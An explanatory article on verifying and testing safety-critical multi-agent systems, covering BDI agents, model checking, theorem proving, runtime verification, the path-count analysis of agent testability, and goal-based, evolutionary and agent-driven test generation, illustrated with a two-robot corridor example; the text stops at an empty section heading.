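# Verification and testing of safety-critical multi-agent systems

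## Agents, multi-agent systems and the ways of checking them

A multi-agent system is software, or a set of machines, in which several programs, called agents, each perceive their surroundings and choose their own actions in pursuit of goals. Examples include robots that share the aisles of a warehouse and lorries that drive in a close column while their computers exchange messages about speed and braking. The behaviour of the whole system results from what the agents do concurrently and what they tell one another, so nobody can determine it by examining a single program.

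A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage, as with driverless cars and pilotless aircraft. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018) surveyed the methods that engineers apply to such machines and concluded that testing and simulation, though common, are not enough on their own to ensure correct behaviour or persuade a certifying authority. They turned to formal methods, which check a mathematical description of a system against a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.

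Most modern software consists of objects, which bundle data with procedures. When one object calls another's public procedure, the procedure runs regardless of the state of the object that owns it. An agent, by contrast, decides whether to act on a request. In *An Overview of Current Trends in European AOSE Research*, Bernon, Cossentino and Pavón (2005) distinguish agents from objects by their autonomy and interaction, but acknowledge that many authors find the two hard to tell apart.

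Some agents are easier to check than others. A neural network that steers a car acts on its own, but its reasons are opaque. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, therefore concentrate on what they call rational agents, which have explicit reasons for their choices. The predominant design is the BDI agent, short for beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its stored information about itself, other agents and the world, and they may be incomplete or false. Its desires are its long-term goals. Its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing, together with the plans it has committed to for reaching them. The programmer writes the plans in advance. One for a delivery robot, in the style of language that Fisher and colleagues use, might look like this:

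```
Goal(cross) : Belief(not other_inside)
   <- Action(enter),
      Action(drive_through),
      +Belief(crossed).
```

The agent's program runs in a loop. In each cycle, it takes in sensor readings and messages, updates its beliefs, chooses an intention and a plan, and carries out a step. For example, if a robot has the goal of crossing a corridor and its belief store doesn't indicate that another robot is inside, it enters, drives through and records that it has crossed.

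### Designing with goals, roles and protocols

Agent-oriented software engineering covers methods for specifying, designing, building and testing agent-based software. An ordinary design describes classes of objects and the calls between them. An agent-oriented design adds the goals each agent pursues, the roles it can take on (such as dispatcher or carrier) and the interaction protocols, which fix who may send which message in what order. Testers can check the system's behaviour against these additions. For example, if a protocol requires a robot to ask for a corridor, wait for a grant and later release the corridor, then entering without a grant is a fault.

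Several development methods apply these ideas. Tropos starts from the actors in an organisation and their goals, and carries that analysis through to detailed design. Developers using Prometheus derive agent types from a system's goals and scenarios, then design the plans inside each agent. INGENIAS describes a system from five viewpoints (organisation, agents, goals and tasks, interactions, environment) and generates program code from that description. Bernon and colleagues found that, as of 2005, the methods had no agreed set of underlying concepts, which kept developers from combining parts of different methods.

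Goal diagrams and message charts of this sort are semi-formal because they have structure but not a full mathematical meaning. *Formal Methods in Agent-Oriented Software Engineering* sorts the mathematical approaches into those that are development methods themselves and those that complement an existing method. Formal Tropos complements Tropos by adding temporal logic to its diagrams, so that a tool can check requirements before anyone has written the program.

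### Two robots and one corridor

Take two robots, A and B, and a corridor too narrow for both. They must never both be in it. Temporal logic, the usual language for such requirements, makes statements about a run of the system, meaning the sequence of states it passes through. The formula □p is true at a given moment if p holds then and at every later moment ("always"). The formula ◇p is true if p holds then or at some later moment ("eventually"). With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the corridor rule is

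□ ¬(inside_A ∧ inside_B)

This is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. Two robots that stay parked forever satisfy it, so a specification also needs liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Here ◇ inside_A is enough. It means that robot A enters the corridor at some point.

The parked robots also show the difference between verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. The parked robots pass verification, but a specification that a parked robot can satisfy is wrong. A proof tool alone cannot settle validation, because the right specification depends on what people wanted. For example, someone has to decide whether a robot is "inside" when its centre has passed the door or when its front bumper has. Formal work sometimes helps with validation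 by accident. Fisher and colleagues describe translating three of the British Rules of the Air into logic to check the agent that controls an unmanned aircraft, and they report that such an exercise can expose inconsistencies within the rules.

Both robots now follow the plan above. Each has three states: away, cleared and inside. A cleared robot has committed to entering after seeing that the other robot was not inside. The design has a fault, although it looks sensible.

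**Testing** means running the system on chosen cases and looking for errors. A tester might send A through before B, then B before A, and find no error. The fault shows only if the second robot looks after the first has looked but before it has entered. If that gap lasts 0.2 seconds and each robot arrives at a random moment within the same minute, they collide in about one run in 150, and a hundred test runs have a slightly better than even chance of all passing. A tester who suspects the fault can choose cases that target the gap. For a tester who doesn't, the difficulty is choosing the cases, and for agent programs the number of possible cases grows very large.

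**Model checking** explores every state that a model of the system can reach. The tool begins with both robots away, works out each possible next step, tests the property in each new state and continues until no new states turn up. Two robots with three states each give nine combinations, and this design can reach all nine, the forbidden one included. The tool then returns a counterexample, an execution that violates the property:

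| Step | Robot A | Robot B | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | away | away | start |
| 1 | cleared | away | A sees that B is not inside |
| 2 | cleared | cleared | B sees that A is not inside |
| 3 | inside | cleared | A drives in |
| 4 | inside | inside | B drives in, and the property fails |

The table shows that the mistake is making looking and entering separate steps. The usual repair is a token, a shared record with the value "free", "A" or "B". A robot becomes cleared only by taking the free token, in one indivisible action, and gives it back on leaving. The model now has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The system can reach five of them, none with both robots inside.

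The liveness property still fails, because B can take the token, cross, return it and take it again forever while A never gets a turn. The counterexample this time is a loop, since no finite wait proves that A will never enter. To exclude it, the designer must either add a rule for taking turns or state the assumption that every robot that keeps asking eventually gets the token.

The methods above check a hand-built model, which may differ from the actual program. Program model checking avoids this problem by exploring the executions of the program itself. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), built by Fisher, Dennis and others, does this for BDI agents. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that the check takes place before operation, so it doesn't slow the running agent.

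**Theorem proving** derives the property from axioms, with a machine checking each step. The natural attempt is induction: show that the rule holds at the start and that no move can break it. For the corridor rule itself the attempt fails. Consider a state in which A is cleared and B is inside. It obeys the rule, and yet A's next move breaks it. The repaired system never gets into that state, but the rule alone does not exclude it, so the proof needs a stronger statement:

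□ ((cleared_X ∨ inside_X) → token = X)

Here ∨ is "or", → is "if … then", and X stands for any robot. The formula means that any robot that is cleared or inside holds the token. This is an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout. It holds at the start because every robot is away. A robot can take the token only when the token is free, and by the invariant no other robot is then cleared or inside. Driving in does not change who holds the token. Only the holder returns the token, and the holder is then away. Every move therefore preserves the invariant, and since the token has one value at a time, two robots cannot both be inside. The proof works for any number of robots, whereas the model checker examined exactly two.

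Finding an invariant and writing a proof that a proof assistant such as Lean will accept takes skill. In *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, Mendez and Kampik (2025) built a small marketplace in which agents trade through a trusted mediator, and proved facts about it in Lean. They report that it takes substantial effort to prove even their demonstration property, that changing an item in a list leaves the list's length unchanged. They also had to prove that two ways of computing a list's length give the same result, because one is better suited to proofs and the other runs faster. The proofs do not cover the external Java libraries that the running program may call.

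**Runtime verification** checks an execution as it happens. A monitor receives the robots' reported positions and raises an alarm when both are inside. It needs no model of how the robots decide, and it works however large the state space is. However, the alarm comes only after the rule has been broken, unless the monitor can also hold the second robot at the door, which makes it runtime enforcement. The monitor checks only runs that happen, and a finite record can never establish that A will *never* enter. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a study of agents built on large language models (LLMs), explicitly gives up proof over the full state space in return for speed, using software that checks individual messages as they pass.

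A question about the guarantees themselves remains. The token proof assumes that "inside" in the model matches "inside" in the building. Fisher and colleagues argue that no model of the real world can be exact, and they propose to verify an agent's choices instead of the outcomes. Their logic has an operator B for "the agent believes". For a robot that searches rubble after an earthquake they verify

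□ (B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

so the robot concludes that it may leave only if it believes it has found someone or believes the area to be empty. A survivor whom the sensors missed does not make the formula false. If a separate analysis shows that the sensors are accurate, the stronger claim about actual survivors follows by deduction.

The division of labour is sensible, but it can leave out a lot, as the corridor example shows. The faulty first design satisfies the rule "a robot enters only if it believes the other is not inside" even in the run that ends in a collision, because B acts on a belief that was true when B looked but has since become out of date. Fisher and colleagues name the accuracy of beliefs as a separate matter for analysis, and in a safety case it can easily be the larger one.

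### State explosion

A computer can easily check nine or 27 states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two agents with ten states each have 100 joint states, because each state of one can coincide with each state of the other. Ten such agents have 10¹⁰, or 10 billion. A model checker that examines a million states a second would get through these in under three hours. It would need more than a day for eleven agents and more than three million years for twenty. Messages multiply the total again. If each of the ten agents has a mailbox that is either empty or holds one of four messages, the 10 billion grows by a factor of 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million.

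These figures are upper bounds, and the real number can be far lower, as in the token system, where only five of 27 combinations are reachable. They are still the reason so much research goes into avoiding the full count. One approach is abstraction, the subject of *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which replaces the system with a simpler model that leaves out detail. If the simpler model allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more, it is an over-approximation, and a safety property proved for it also holds for the real system. AJPF over-approximates an agent's surroundings by allowing every combination of perceptions. The drawback is false alarms, which are counterexamples that could never occur in the real world.

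Another way to reduce the number of states is to check agents one at a time. Ten agents with ten states each have 10 billion combined states, but checking them separately involves only a hundred in total. Each check then depends on assumptions about the other agents' behavior. Fisher and colleagues consider two rescue robots, one that searches and one that lifts rubble. They show that a message about a trapped person eventually leads the lifter to believe that the person is free. To show this, they must assume that whenever the lifter sets out to free someone, it will eventually believe the rubble is clear. The robots' cooperation also depends on reliable communication, which checking either robot alone cannot establish.

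Alternating-time Temporal Logic expresses what a group of agents can bring about regardless of what the other agents do. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) restates the result that checking such abilities is undecidable when agents see only part of the situation and remember everything they have seen. No algorithm can therefore answer every case, however powerful the computer.

### Why agents are harder to check than ordinary programs

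Any large program has too many states to test exhaustively. Agents add difficulties of their own, and the corridor already contains most of them.

Concurrency is the most familiar difficulty in testing multi-agent systems. The agents run at the same time, and the outcome depends on the order of their steps. A tester does not normally control that order, so two runs with identical inputs can end differently.

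When a plan fails, a BDI agent also looks for another plan for the same goal, but the failed plan has already changed the world. Suppose robot A takes the token, stalls at the door and abandons its plan. Its next plan begins by waiting for a free token, but A still holds the token, so both robots wait forever. Each plan is correct when run from a clean start. Messages that arrive halfway through a plan cause similar errors. Fisher and colleagues tried and failed to prove that a satellite's agent would always get back onto its path. The failed attempt led them to several bugs, including one in which an order to change position, received during a repair, could leave the satellite trying to move to two places at once.

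The environment is also open. People walk into the corridor, messages get lost, and a contractor may bring in a third robot whose software was not designed to use the token. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research centre, says that the normal sequence of tests cannot cover every decision context an autonomous system could face, and that some systems keep changing their own logic after delivery.

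Finally, some faults belong to no single agent. In the first corridor design, robots A and B each enter only after seeing that the other is not inside. Either program would pass an inspection against that rule, but the robots can still collide when both are running, and a test of one robot in an empty building cannot produce that collision. Mendez and Kampik conclude from this dynamic behaviour that model checking a multi-agent system can be as intractable as trying to reach substantial coverage with tests.

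### Which methods researchers have used

*Agent systems verification* (Abu Bakar and Selamat, 2018) maps 231 studies published between 1995 and January 2017 by technique, stage of development and property checked. Model checking and other formal or model-based methods form the largest group, with 96 works (44%), followed by testing and debugging during development, with 36 (17%). Runtime verification has 20 (9%). These percentages fit a total of about 218 studies better than 231, and the paper does not explain the difference, but the ranking is the same either way. About half of the work (49%) applies at the design stage, 27% during development and 25% at runtime.

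In Abu Bakar and Selamat's review, 47 works check temporal properties in general and 23 check what agents know, but only 15 check safety as such. Most of the effort goes into confirming that a property holds rather than finding faults. The review found that detecting faults in what it calls quality properties, such as safety, reliability and trust, was "yet to be explored". The review's counts cover what academics publish, which may not match what manufacturers do before delivery. Because proofs make good papers, the published work will also tend to look formal.

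The mapping also predates LLM agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys that newer field and finds researchers trying the same families of techniques. It finds runtime monitoring the most mature, and none of the studies it includes demonstrates model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks.

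## How many tests an agent program needs

Whether testing can be enough for an agent program depends on how many tests it would take. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated that number for BDI agents. They analysed a single agent pursuing a single goal and deliberately left out concurrency, because its effects on testing were already well known.

A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is sufficient. Winikoff and Cranefield chose "all paths", which requires the tests to cover every possible path through the program. A program with one if-statement has two paths and needs two tests. Loops usually make this rule impractical because each extra iteration creates another path, but the agent programs in their main analysis have no loops. They chose this rule over weaker ones because an agent's history affects its behaviour,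 as it did for the robot that stalled while holding the token.

### The goal-plan tree

The programmer of a BDI agent writes several alternative plans for a goal, and those plans contain subgoals with plans of their own, which forms a goal-plan tree. A goal is achieved if one of its plans succeeds, but a plan succeeds only if all of its subgoals are achieved in order.

Suppose the delivery robot has to reach the far side of a building. It can take the corridor or cross the yard. The corridor plan has two subgoals, getting the token and driving through. The robot can request the token by radio or press a button on the wall, and it can steer by camera or by radio markers along the floor. The yard plan also has two subgoals, each with two simple plans.

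Winikoff and Cranefield assume a uniform tree, in which every goal has j plans, every plan above the bottom layer has k subgoals, and there are d layers of goals. The robot's tree has j = 2, k = 2 and d = 2. Let n(d) be the number of ways to achieve the top goal when nothing goes wrong. The choices for a plan's k subgoals multiply, and the j plans are alternatives, so their counts add:

n(d) = j × n(d−1)^k, with n(0) = 1

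The starting value stands for a plan without subgoals, which can succeed in only one way. For the robot, n(1) = 2 and n(2) = 2 × 2² = 8. A third layer gives 2 × 8² = 128. With three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, the sequence is 3, then 3 × 3³ = 81, then 3 × 81³ = 1,594,323. A fast simulator could still run that many tests.

### What failure adds

Actions can also fail. In their tables, Winikoff and Cranefield put one action before, between and after the subgoals of each plan, and a plan at the bottom of the tree is a single action. Write S and F for the numbers of successful and failed runs of a goal, and s and f for those of a plan. A bottom plan has s = f = 1. For a plan with k subgoals,

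s = S^k

f = 1 + (F + S) × (1 + S + … + S^(k−1))

The 1 counts the run in which the first action fails. After that, a subgoal can fail in F ways, or succeed in S ways and be followed by an action that fails. The powers of S count the ways the earlier subgoals can succeed.

If the agent gives up when its chosen plan fails, a goal has S = j × s and F = j × f. The tree with j = k = 2 and d = 3 then has 128 successful runs and 614 failed ones. Many BDI platforms don't give up. The agent tries a plan it has not yet used, and the goal fails only when all j plans have failed:

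F = j! × f^j

S = j × s + j(j−1) × f × s + … + j! × f^(j−1) × s

Here j! is the number of orders in which the agent can try the plans. With two plans, the second formula becomes S = 2s(1 + f), compared with 2s for an agent that gives up. Each way the first plan can fail can now be followed by any successful run of the second, so the number of successful runs grows by a factor of 1 + f.

The smallest tree shows how this builds up. A bottom goal with two one-action plans, a and b, has six runs: a works; a fails and b works; both fail; and the same three starting with b. So S = 4 and F = 2. One layer up, s = 4² = 16 and f = 1 + 6 × 5 = 31, which gives S = 2 × 16 × 32 = 1,024 and F = 2 × 31² = 1,922. At the top, s = 1,048,576 and f = 3,019,651. The goal now has 6,332,669,231,104 successful runs instead of 128. Winikoff and Cranefield's results for four trees are:

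| j, k, d | Goals | Actions | Successful runs, agent gives up | Successful runs, agent tries other plans | Failed runs, agent tries other plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 21 | 62 | 128 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹³ |
| 3, 3, 3 | 91 | 363 | 1,594,323 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 2, 3, 4 | 259 | 776 | 1.10 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 7.23 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 3, 4, 3 | 157 | 627 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 7.82 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

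Trying other plans is still very useful to the agent. If each action independently fails 5% of the time and an untried plan is always usable, the top goal of the second tree fails 72% of the time when the agent gives up and 0.81% of the time when it tries other plans. But this makes testing harder. More of the possible runs fail than succeed, but the failing ones seldom happen, so ordinary testing rarely reaches them.

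### Conventional programs and a real agent system

Conventional programs can have many paths too. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the largest number of paths that a loop-free program of a given size can have, counting one statement as one agent action. The maximum for 62 statements is about 7 billion, roughly a thousandth of the number of successful runs of the smallest agent. For 363 statements it is 5.39 × 10⁵⁷, compared with 10¹⁰⁷ for the agent of that size. Most conventional programs are far below the maximum. Among all possible programs with seven statements, the average is 4.4 paths and the maximum is 12.

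The comparison supports the claim that agents are harder to test. It also shows how demanding the criterion is, since even a conventional program of a few hundred statements can have more paths than anyone could test.

Winikoff and Cranefield checked their model against JACK, an industrial BDI platform. They programmed two small goal-plan trees, forced the platform through every combination of choices and failures, and got exactly the 6 and 162 runs that the model predicts. They also counted the runs for a published 57-goal tree from a workflow system at the car maker Daimler. Without failure handling, the tree has 294,912 successful runs. With failure handling, it has 9.66 × 10¹¹ if each plan at the bottom of the tree has one action, and 2.98 × 10²⁰ if each has four. The system's developers had specified ten test scenarios and reported that it was challenging to define plan conditions that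 gave correct behaviour in all ten.

Winikoff and Cranefield describe the real system's behaviour space as "somewhat smaller" than those of the uniform trees, which understates the difference. With one action per bottom plan, the Daimler tree has fewer successful runs than the uniform tree with 21 goals, and about 10⁹⁵ times fewer than the one with 91. This is partly because the Daimler tree offers a choice of plans only at the bottom. They reply that agents more typically have choices at every level, and that Daimler's bottom plans are more complicated than a sequence of actions. Both points are fair, but one diagram is little evidence about real agents. The uniform trees are more useful for showing what drives the growth than for predicting the count for a particular program.

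### Covering branches instead of paths

A weaker and more common criterion is "all edges", or branch coverage. It requires the tests to take every branch of every decision at least once, in any combination. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, calculated how many tests the same four trees need under this criterion.

The robot's corridor plan needs 26 tests for path coverage but only eight for branch coverage, because branch coverage does not require every combination of the two subgoals' runs. The subgoals are getting the token and then driving through, and each has six possible runs, four successful and two failed. The plan ends if the first subgoal fails, while each of its four successes can be followed by any of the six runs of the second, so there are 2 + 4 × 6 = 26 paths. For branch coverage, two tests make the first subgoal fail, and the other six cover the runs of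 the second while using each success of the first at least once.

| j, k, d | Agent, all branches | Conventional program of the same size | The same, with 1% exception handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

The columns for conventional programs show the maximum number of tests such a program could need. An exception handler runs when something goes wrong, so it is the nearest conventional equivalent of a backup plan. Agents still need more tests in most rows, though not in the third, and all the agent figures are feasible. Winikoff also reports that switching off failure handling enormously reduces the number of paths but does not reduce the number of branch tests much. The explosion in paths therefore comes from combinations of failures and recoveries, which branch coverage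 does not require testing.

Those combinations can hide serious faults. Suppose a failed request for the token jams the robot's radio, and the robot needs the radio to steer by the floor markers. The fault appears only in a run that includes both a failed token request and steering by markers. Eight tests can cover every branch and still miss it, because the only run with a failed request may be one in which the camera works straight away and the markers aren't used. Winikoff (2016) made the same point in general terms in *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, arguing that branch coverage is a minimum even for ordinary software, and that agents may be more affected than ordinary software by the history of their dealings with their environment.

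### Does the number of paths rule out testing?

Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that assuring a whole BDI system through testing is not feasible. If a program has about 10¹³ paths, tens of thousands of tests cover far less than a millionth of them. This calculation shows only that no practical set of tests can satisfy the all-paths criterion. Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that test results provide little information about the untested paths.

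That assumption is too strong. A mistake that shows whenever a plan runs will show on an enormous number of paths, and the tester needs to run only one of them to find it. Tests can also support a statistical claim without covering every path. If 3,000 runs chosen at random, with the same probabilities as in real use, all pass, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than one run in a thousand goes wrong, however many paths the program has. This would be good enough for many business systems.

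Testing a sample of runs is often not enough for safety-critical systems. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure, and those runs have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange in an open environment. Ignoring far-fetched runs in which almost everything fails doesn't help much either. When Winikoff and Cranefield counted only runs in which at most 10% of the actions fail, the second tree still had 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful runs.

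Testing the parts separately looks more promising. If subgoals in the smallest tree only report success or failure and have no other lasting effect, each of the 16 bottom goals needs six tests. Each of the five goals above them needs 62, with its subgoals replaced by stand-ins that succeed or fail on command. The total is 406 tests instead of about 25 trillion.

An agent's subgoals may not be independent, because its plans share one set of beliefs and act on one world. One subgoal can leave behind a problem, such as a jammed radio, that affects another. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore object that a tester can hardly cover all the situations in which an agent might attempt a subgoal. Their objection applies to agents whose plans interfere with one another, and a designer can reduce that interference. If the subgoals can be shown not to interfere, most of the explosion in the number of tests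 disappears.

The path count is too low in other respects. It ignores data values, so a program that squares a number has one path, whatever the number is. It also ignores concurrency. A failure-free run of the smallest tree takes 13 actions, and two agents that each carry out such a run can interleave their actions in 10,400,600 ways.

Winikoff and Cranefield call their analysis "somewhat pessimistic". They consider keeping trees shallow or turning off failure handling, but either would sacrifice the flexibility that makes BDI agents attractive. They see some promise in automatic test generation and in model checking, although in 2014 model checkers could handle only small agent programs. They recommend building safeguards around the agent when a mistake would have dire consequences, much as an airliner carries a co-pilot.

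### Testing and proof together

Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, had already argued for combining testing and proof. The paper points out that proofs of parts can fit together in a way that tests of parts do not. If a proof shows that a plan's first subgoal always leaves the world in the state that the proof for the second assumes, the two proofs together cover the whole plan. However, proofs can rest on assumptions nobody has noticed.

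His example is a simulated robot that collects rubbish on a grid and takes it to bins. He proved by hand that it always finishes, using a number that combines the uncollected rubbish, the unexplored squares and half the robot's load. Sensing, picking up and dropping all lower this number, the robot never makes two moves in a row, and the grid is clean when the number reaches zero. He then ran the program from starting states in which the robot had false beliefs about some squares. In some runs it stopped with rubbish still on the grid, and in others it tried endlessly to pick up rubbish that wasn't there. The proof depended on the unstated assumptions that the robot's beliefs were true and that there was at least one bin.

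To connect tests with proofs, Winikoff proposes a series of comparisons that change one thing at a time. He first ran the program from every possible starting state in a tiny world, a grid of four squares. Within the limits he set, there were 35,840,000 such states, and the runs took just under 44 minutes. They produced four kinds of error. A hundred random tests had found two of them, and a thousand found all four in less than half a second. Next he exhaustively explored an abstract model of the robot to check whether it failed in the same places as the program. It did, except that the model reported an error when the recorded amount of rubbish on a square fell below zero, while the program kept running. The remaining step is to compare the results for tiny worlds with a proof that covers worlds of every size, in case some errors appear only in larger worlds.

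In this experiment, a thousand random tests found every kind of error that nearly 36 million runs did, which is also evidence against giving too much weight to large numbers of cases. However, the robot is very simple, and Winikoff chose how often the random tests gave it false beliefs. A fault that appears only after a rare sequence of failures would be much harder to find by chance.

He also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk, and the evidence to cover more than the code. He cites an analysis of roughly 1,100 deaths caused by computer failures up to 1992, which attributed over 90% to faulty interaction between people and computers and no more than 3% to software bugs. A proof that a program meets its specification would have addressed only the deaths from software bugs, though the figures are old. He therefore recommends that developers use tests and proofs as evidence in an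 assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the rubbish robot, the top-level claim would be that the floor is clean, not just that the robot believes it is.

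## Generating tests from agent models: a cleaning robot and an assembly robot

Testers cannot run every path through an agent program, so they need a way to choose the important ones. The goals, plans and message protocols in an agent-oriented design are a natural basis for that choice.

### From goals to tests

Tropos developers start from the goals of a system's stakeholders and work from there to a design, as Morandini, Dalpiaz and colleagues set out in *The Tropos Software Engineering Methodology*. Nguyen, Perini and Tonella (2006), in *A Goal-Oriented Software Testing Methodology*, added a way of deriving test cases from this analysis. Nguyen developed it further in his doctoral thesis, *Testing Techniques for Software Agents* (2008), with a team of cleaning agents as the running example. Tests for such a team could look like this:

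| Level | Part of the design | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One plan | Run the plan for moving with a clear path, then with a blocked one |
| Agent | One agent's goals and its choice of plans | Put waste near a robot whose battery is almost flat, and check that it recharges first |
| Integration | Shared goals and message protocols | Let one robot announce some waste, and check that exactly one other robot collects it |
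| System | Goals of the whole system | Let the team clean a full hall |
| Acceptance | Goals of the stakeholders | Let the building's manager judge whether the hall is clean enough by opening time |

A link between a goal and a plan in the diagram gives the outline of a test that creates a situation in which the goal arises, lets the agent act and checks whether it achieves the goal. Software can generate these outlines, but in Nguyen's method a person has to fill in the inputs and the expected behaviour.

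Tests of message protocols are easier to automate. A tester agent takes one side of the conversation and sends messages to the agent under test. Nguyen generates the contents of these messages from an interaction ontology, which defines the terms agents may use and their possible values. In a book-trading system, for example, the tester agent could offer an ordinary price and then a negative one. He reports that this technique detects communication faults well, while random generation is effective at revealing crashes.

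Writing tests during the design can expose problems before any code exists. Whoever writes the acceptance test for a clean hall must decide how clean the hall has to be, and may discover that the stakeholders disagree. However, the tests also miss whatever the design leaves out. If nobody considered what happens when a child walks off with the waste bin, no goal, plan or protocol will lead to a test of it. The method also needs written goals and plans, which is a difficulty for agents built on LLMs.

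Integration testing matters most for faults that can't be traced to a single agent. In *Structured integration test suite generation process for multi agent system*, Houhamdi and Athamena derive integration tests from Tropos goals, so that testers can observe properties that emerge only when agents interact. A goal diagram shows which agents must cooperate, but not which order of their steps will cause a failure. In an integration test of the two robots in the corridor, a tester or a search algorithm would still have to find the timing that causes one.

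### Breeding difficult environments for a cleaning agent

Some goals have no moment at which an agent achieves them. "Be robust" is an example, and Tropos calls such quality goals softgoals. To test one, Nguyen turns it into something measurable. For the simulated cleaning agent he recorded the distance to the closest obstacle throughout a run. If d(t) is this distance at time t, a simple score for a test environment m is

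f(m) = the smallest value of d(t) during the run

An environment scores 0.5 if the closest the agent gets to an obstacle is half a metre, and 0 if the agent hits something. A function that scores candidates in a search is called a fitness function. Here a low score means a good test, because the tester wants environments in which the agent does badly. For the goal of never running out of power, the score could be the lowest battery level instead.

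An evolutionary algorithm then searches for such environments. Nguyen encodes each one as a grid of cells, for example six by six, whose contents describe the area to be cleaned. The search proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Create a set of grids, at random or from existing tests.
2. Run the agent in each grid and calculate the score.
3. Keep the grids in which the agent did worst.
4. Make new grids by combining parts of these and changing a few cells.
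5. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out or the scores stop improving.

A simplified calculation shows why this can be much better than random testing. Suppose each of the 36 cells is either empty or blocked, which gives about 69 billion grids, and the agent crashes only if 20 particular cells have the right contents. Random testing would need about a million grids on average to find a crash. Suppose also that each correct cell brings the agent a little closer to an obstacle. A search that changes one random cell at a time, and undoes any change that makes the score worse, would then need about 130 runs even if all 20 cells start out wrong. At a minute per run, the search would take a little over two hours, and random testing would take about two years.

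The advantage depends entirely on the partial credit. If the agent keeps a safe distance in every grid except the ones where it crashes, the score cannot guide the search toward a crash, and the search does no better than chance.

*Evolutionary testing of autonomous software agents* (2012) evaluated the approach with two simulated agents and found it effective in producing good test cases automatically. A good test case here means a demanding one, which does not always reveal a fault, because the search may surround the agent with obstacles so tightly that any robot would touch one. Before attributing a failure to the program, a tester should check whether a competent agent could have done better in the same grid. Failures found this way also cannot be used to estimate how often the agent would fail in an ordinary building, because the search is designed to find unusual ones.

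The cleaning agent may also behave differently on two runs in the same grid. Nguyen plots the distances from two executions of one test case side by side, and compares test cases with box plots, which show the spread of the results. A tester who ran the agent only once in each grid could discard a dangerous grid because the agent was lucky.

### A robot that hands over table legs

The cleaning agent is the program under test, but agents can also generate tests for other programs. A group in Bristol used them this way to test the program that controls BERT2, a humanoid torso with arms that helps a person assemble a table (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016, *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*).

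The person asks aloud for a leg. The robot picks one up, holds it out and gives a signal, and the person says they are ready to take it. The robot has a limited time to read three sensors, which indicate whether the person is looking at the leg, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. If all three indicate that the person is ready, the robot should let go. For the other seven combinations of readings, it should keep hold of the leg and then put it aside. Four successful handovers complete the table, but the person may get bored and give up at any point.

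Random inputs rarely get far into such a conversation because the steps have to come in the right order. Araiza-Illan and colleagues therefore wrote the person as a BDI agent, with plans for asking, waiting and losing interest, and wrote another BDI agent as a simplified copy of the robot's program. These agents, which are not themselves under test, act out the interaction quickly and in outline. The result becomes a script for a slower, more realistic simulation.

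A "meta" agent controls what happens by giving the other agents beliefs. Suppose it gives the human agent a belief that triggers the plan for requesting a leg. The human agent sends the request, and the robot agent stops waiting and fetches the leg. The software records this exchange and removes the robot's part, leaving an abstract test such as "ask for a leg, wait for the signal, say you are ready, look at the leg". A second step adds details by sampling from permitted ranges, for example speaking for five seconds, waiting for at most sixty, and turning the head by a certain angle.

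A simulated person then follows the script in Gazebo, a three-dimensional physics simulator. The robot is also simulated, but it runs the real control program, which has 264 executable lines of Python. The sensors sometimes give wrong readings, for instance because the leg wobbles in the robot's hand or something blocks the camera's view.

Assertion monitors, a form of runtime verification, check the requirements during each test. For example, one monitor starts when all three sensors indicate that the person is ready, then checks that the robot releases the leg in time. If the sensors never all indicate readiness, the monitor doesn't start, and the test counts as "not checked" for that requirement.

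The meta agent can choose from 38 beliefs. Four specify the number of legs requested, two specify whether the person gets bored, and 32 specify the eight possible sensor combinations for each of four legs. That makes 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, possible sets of beliefs. At five seconds per test, generating a test from every set would take more than 40,000 years.

Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, compared choosing beliefs for the agents by hand, at random and by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The learner received 100 points when the beliefs it chose made the human and robot agents use as many of their plans as possible, and lost 100 when they used few. This is a form of coverage-driven verification, a method from microelectronics that measures what the tests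 have exercised and uses the results to choose further tests. The learner settled on its choices after about 300 runs, which took three hours.

The learned tests reached the highest achievable code coverage without anyone having to select beliefs, and the paper concludes that learning clearly outperforms existing approaches. The monitors' results are less favourable. The rule that the robot must release the leg when the person is ready applied in 91 of the 138 hand-picked tests, but in only 24 of the 134 learned ones, seven of the 100 from random beliefs and one of the 100 assembled from random commands. The robot broke this rule only once, by releasing the leg too late in a hand-picked test. Learning saved labour but didn't find more faults. This is unsurprising, because the learner was rewarded for using many plans, whereas the search for difficult cleaning environments rewards bad behaviour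 by the agent under test.

### Agents, automata and random tests compared

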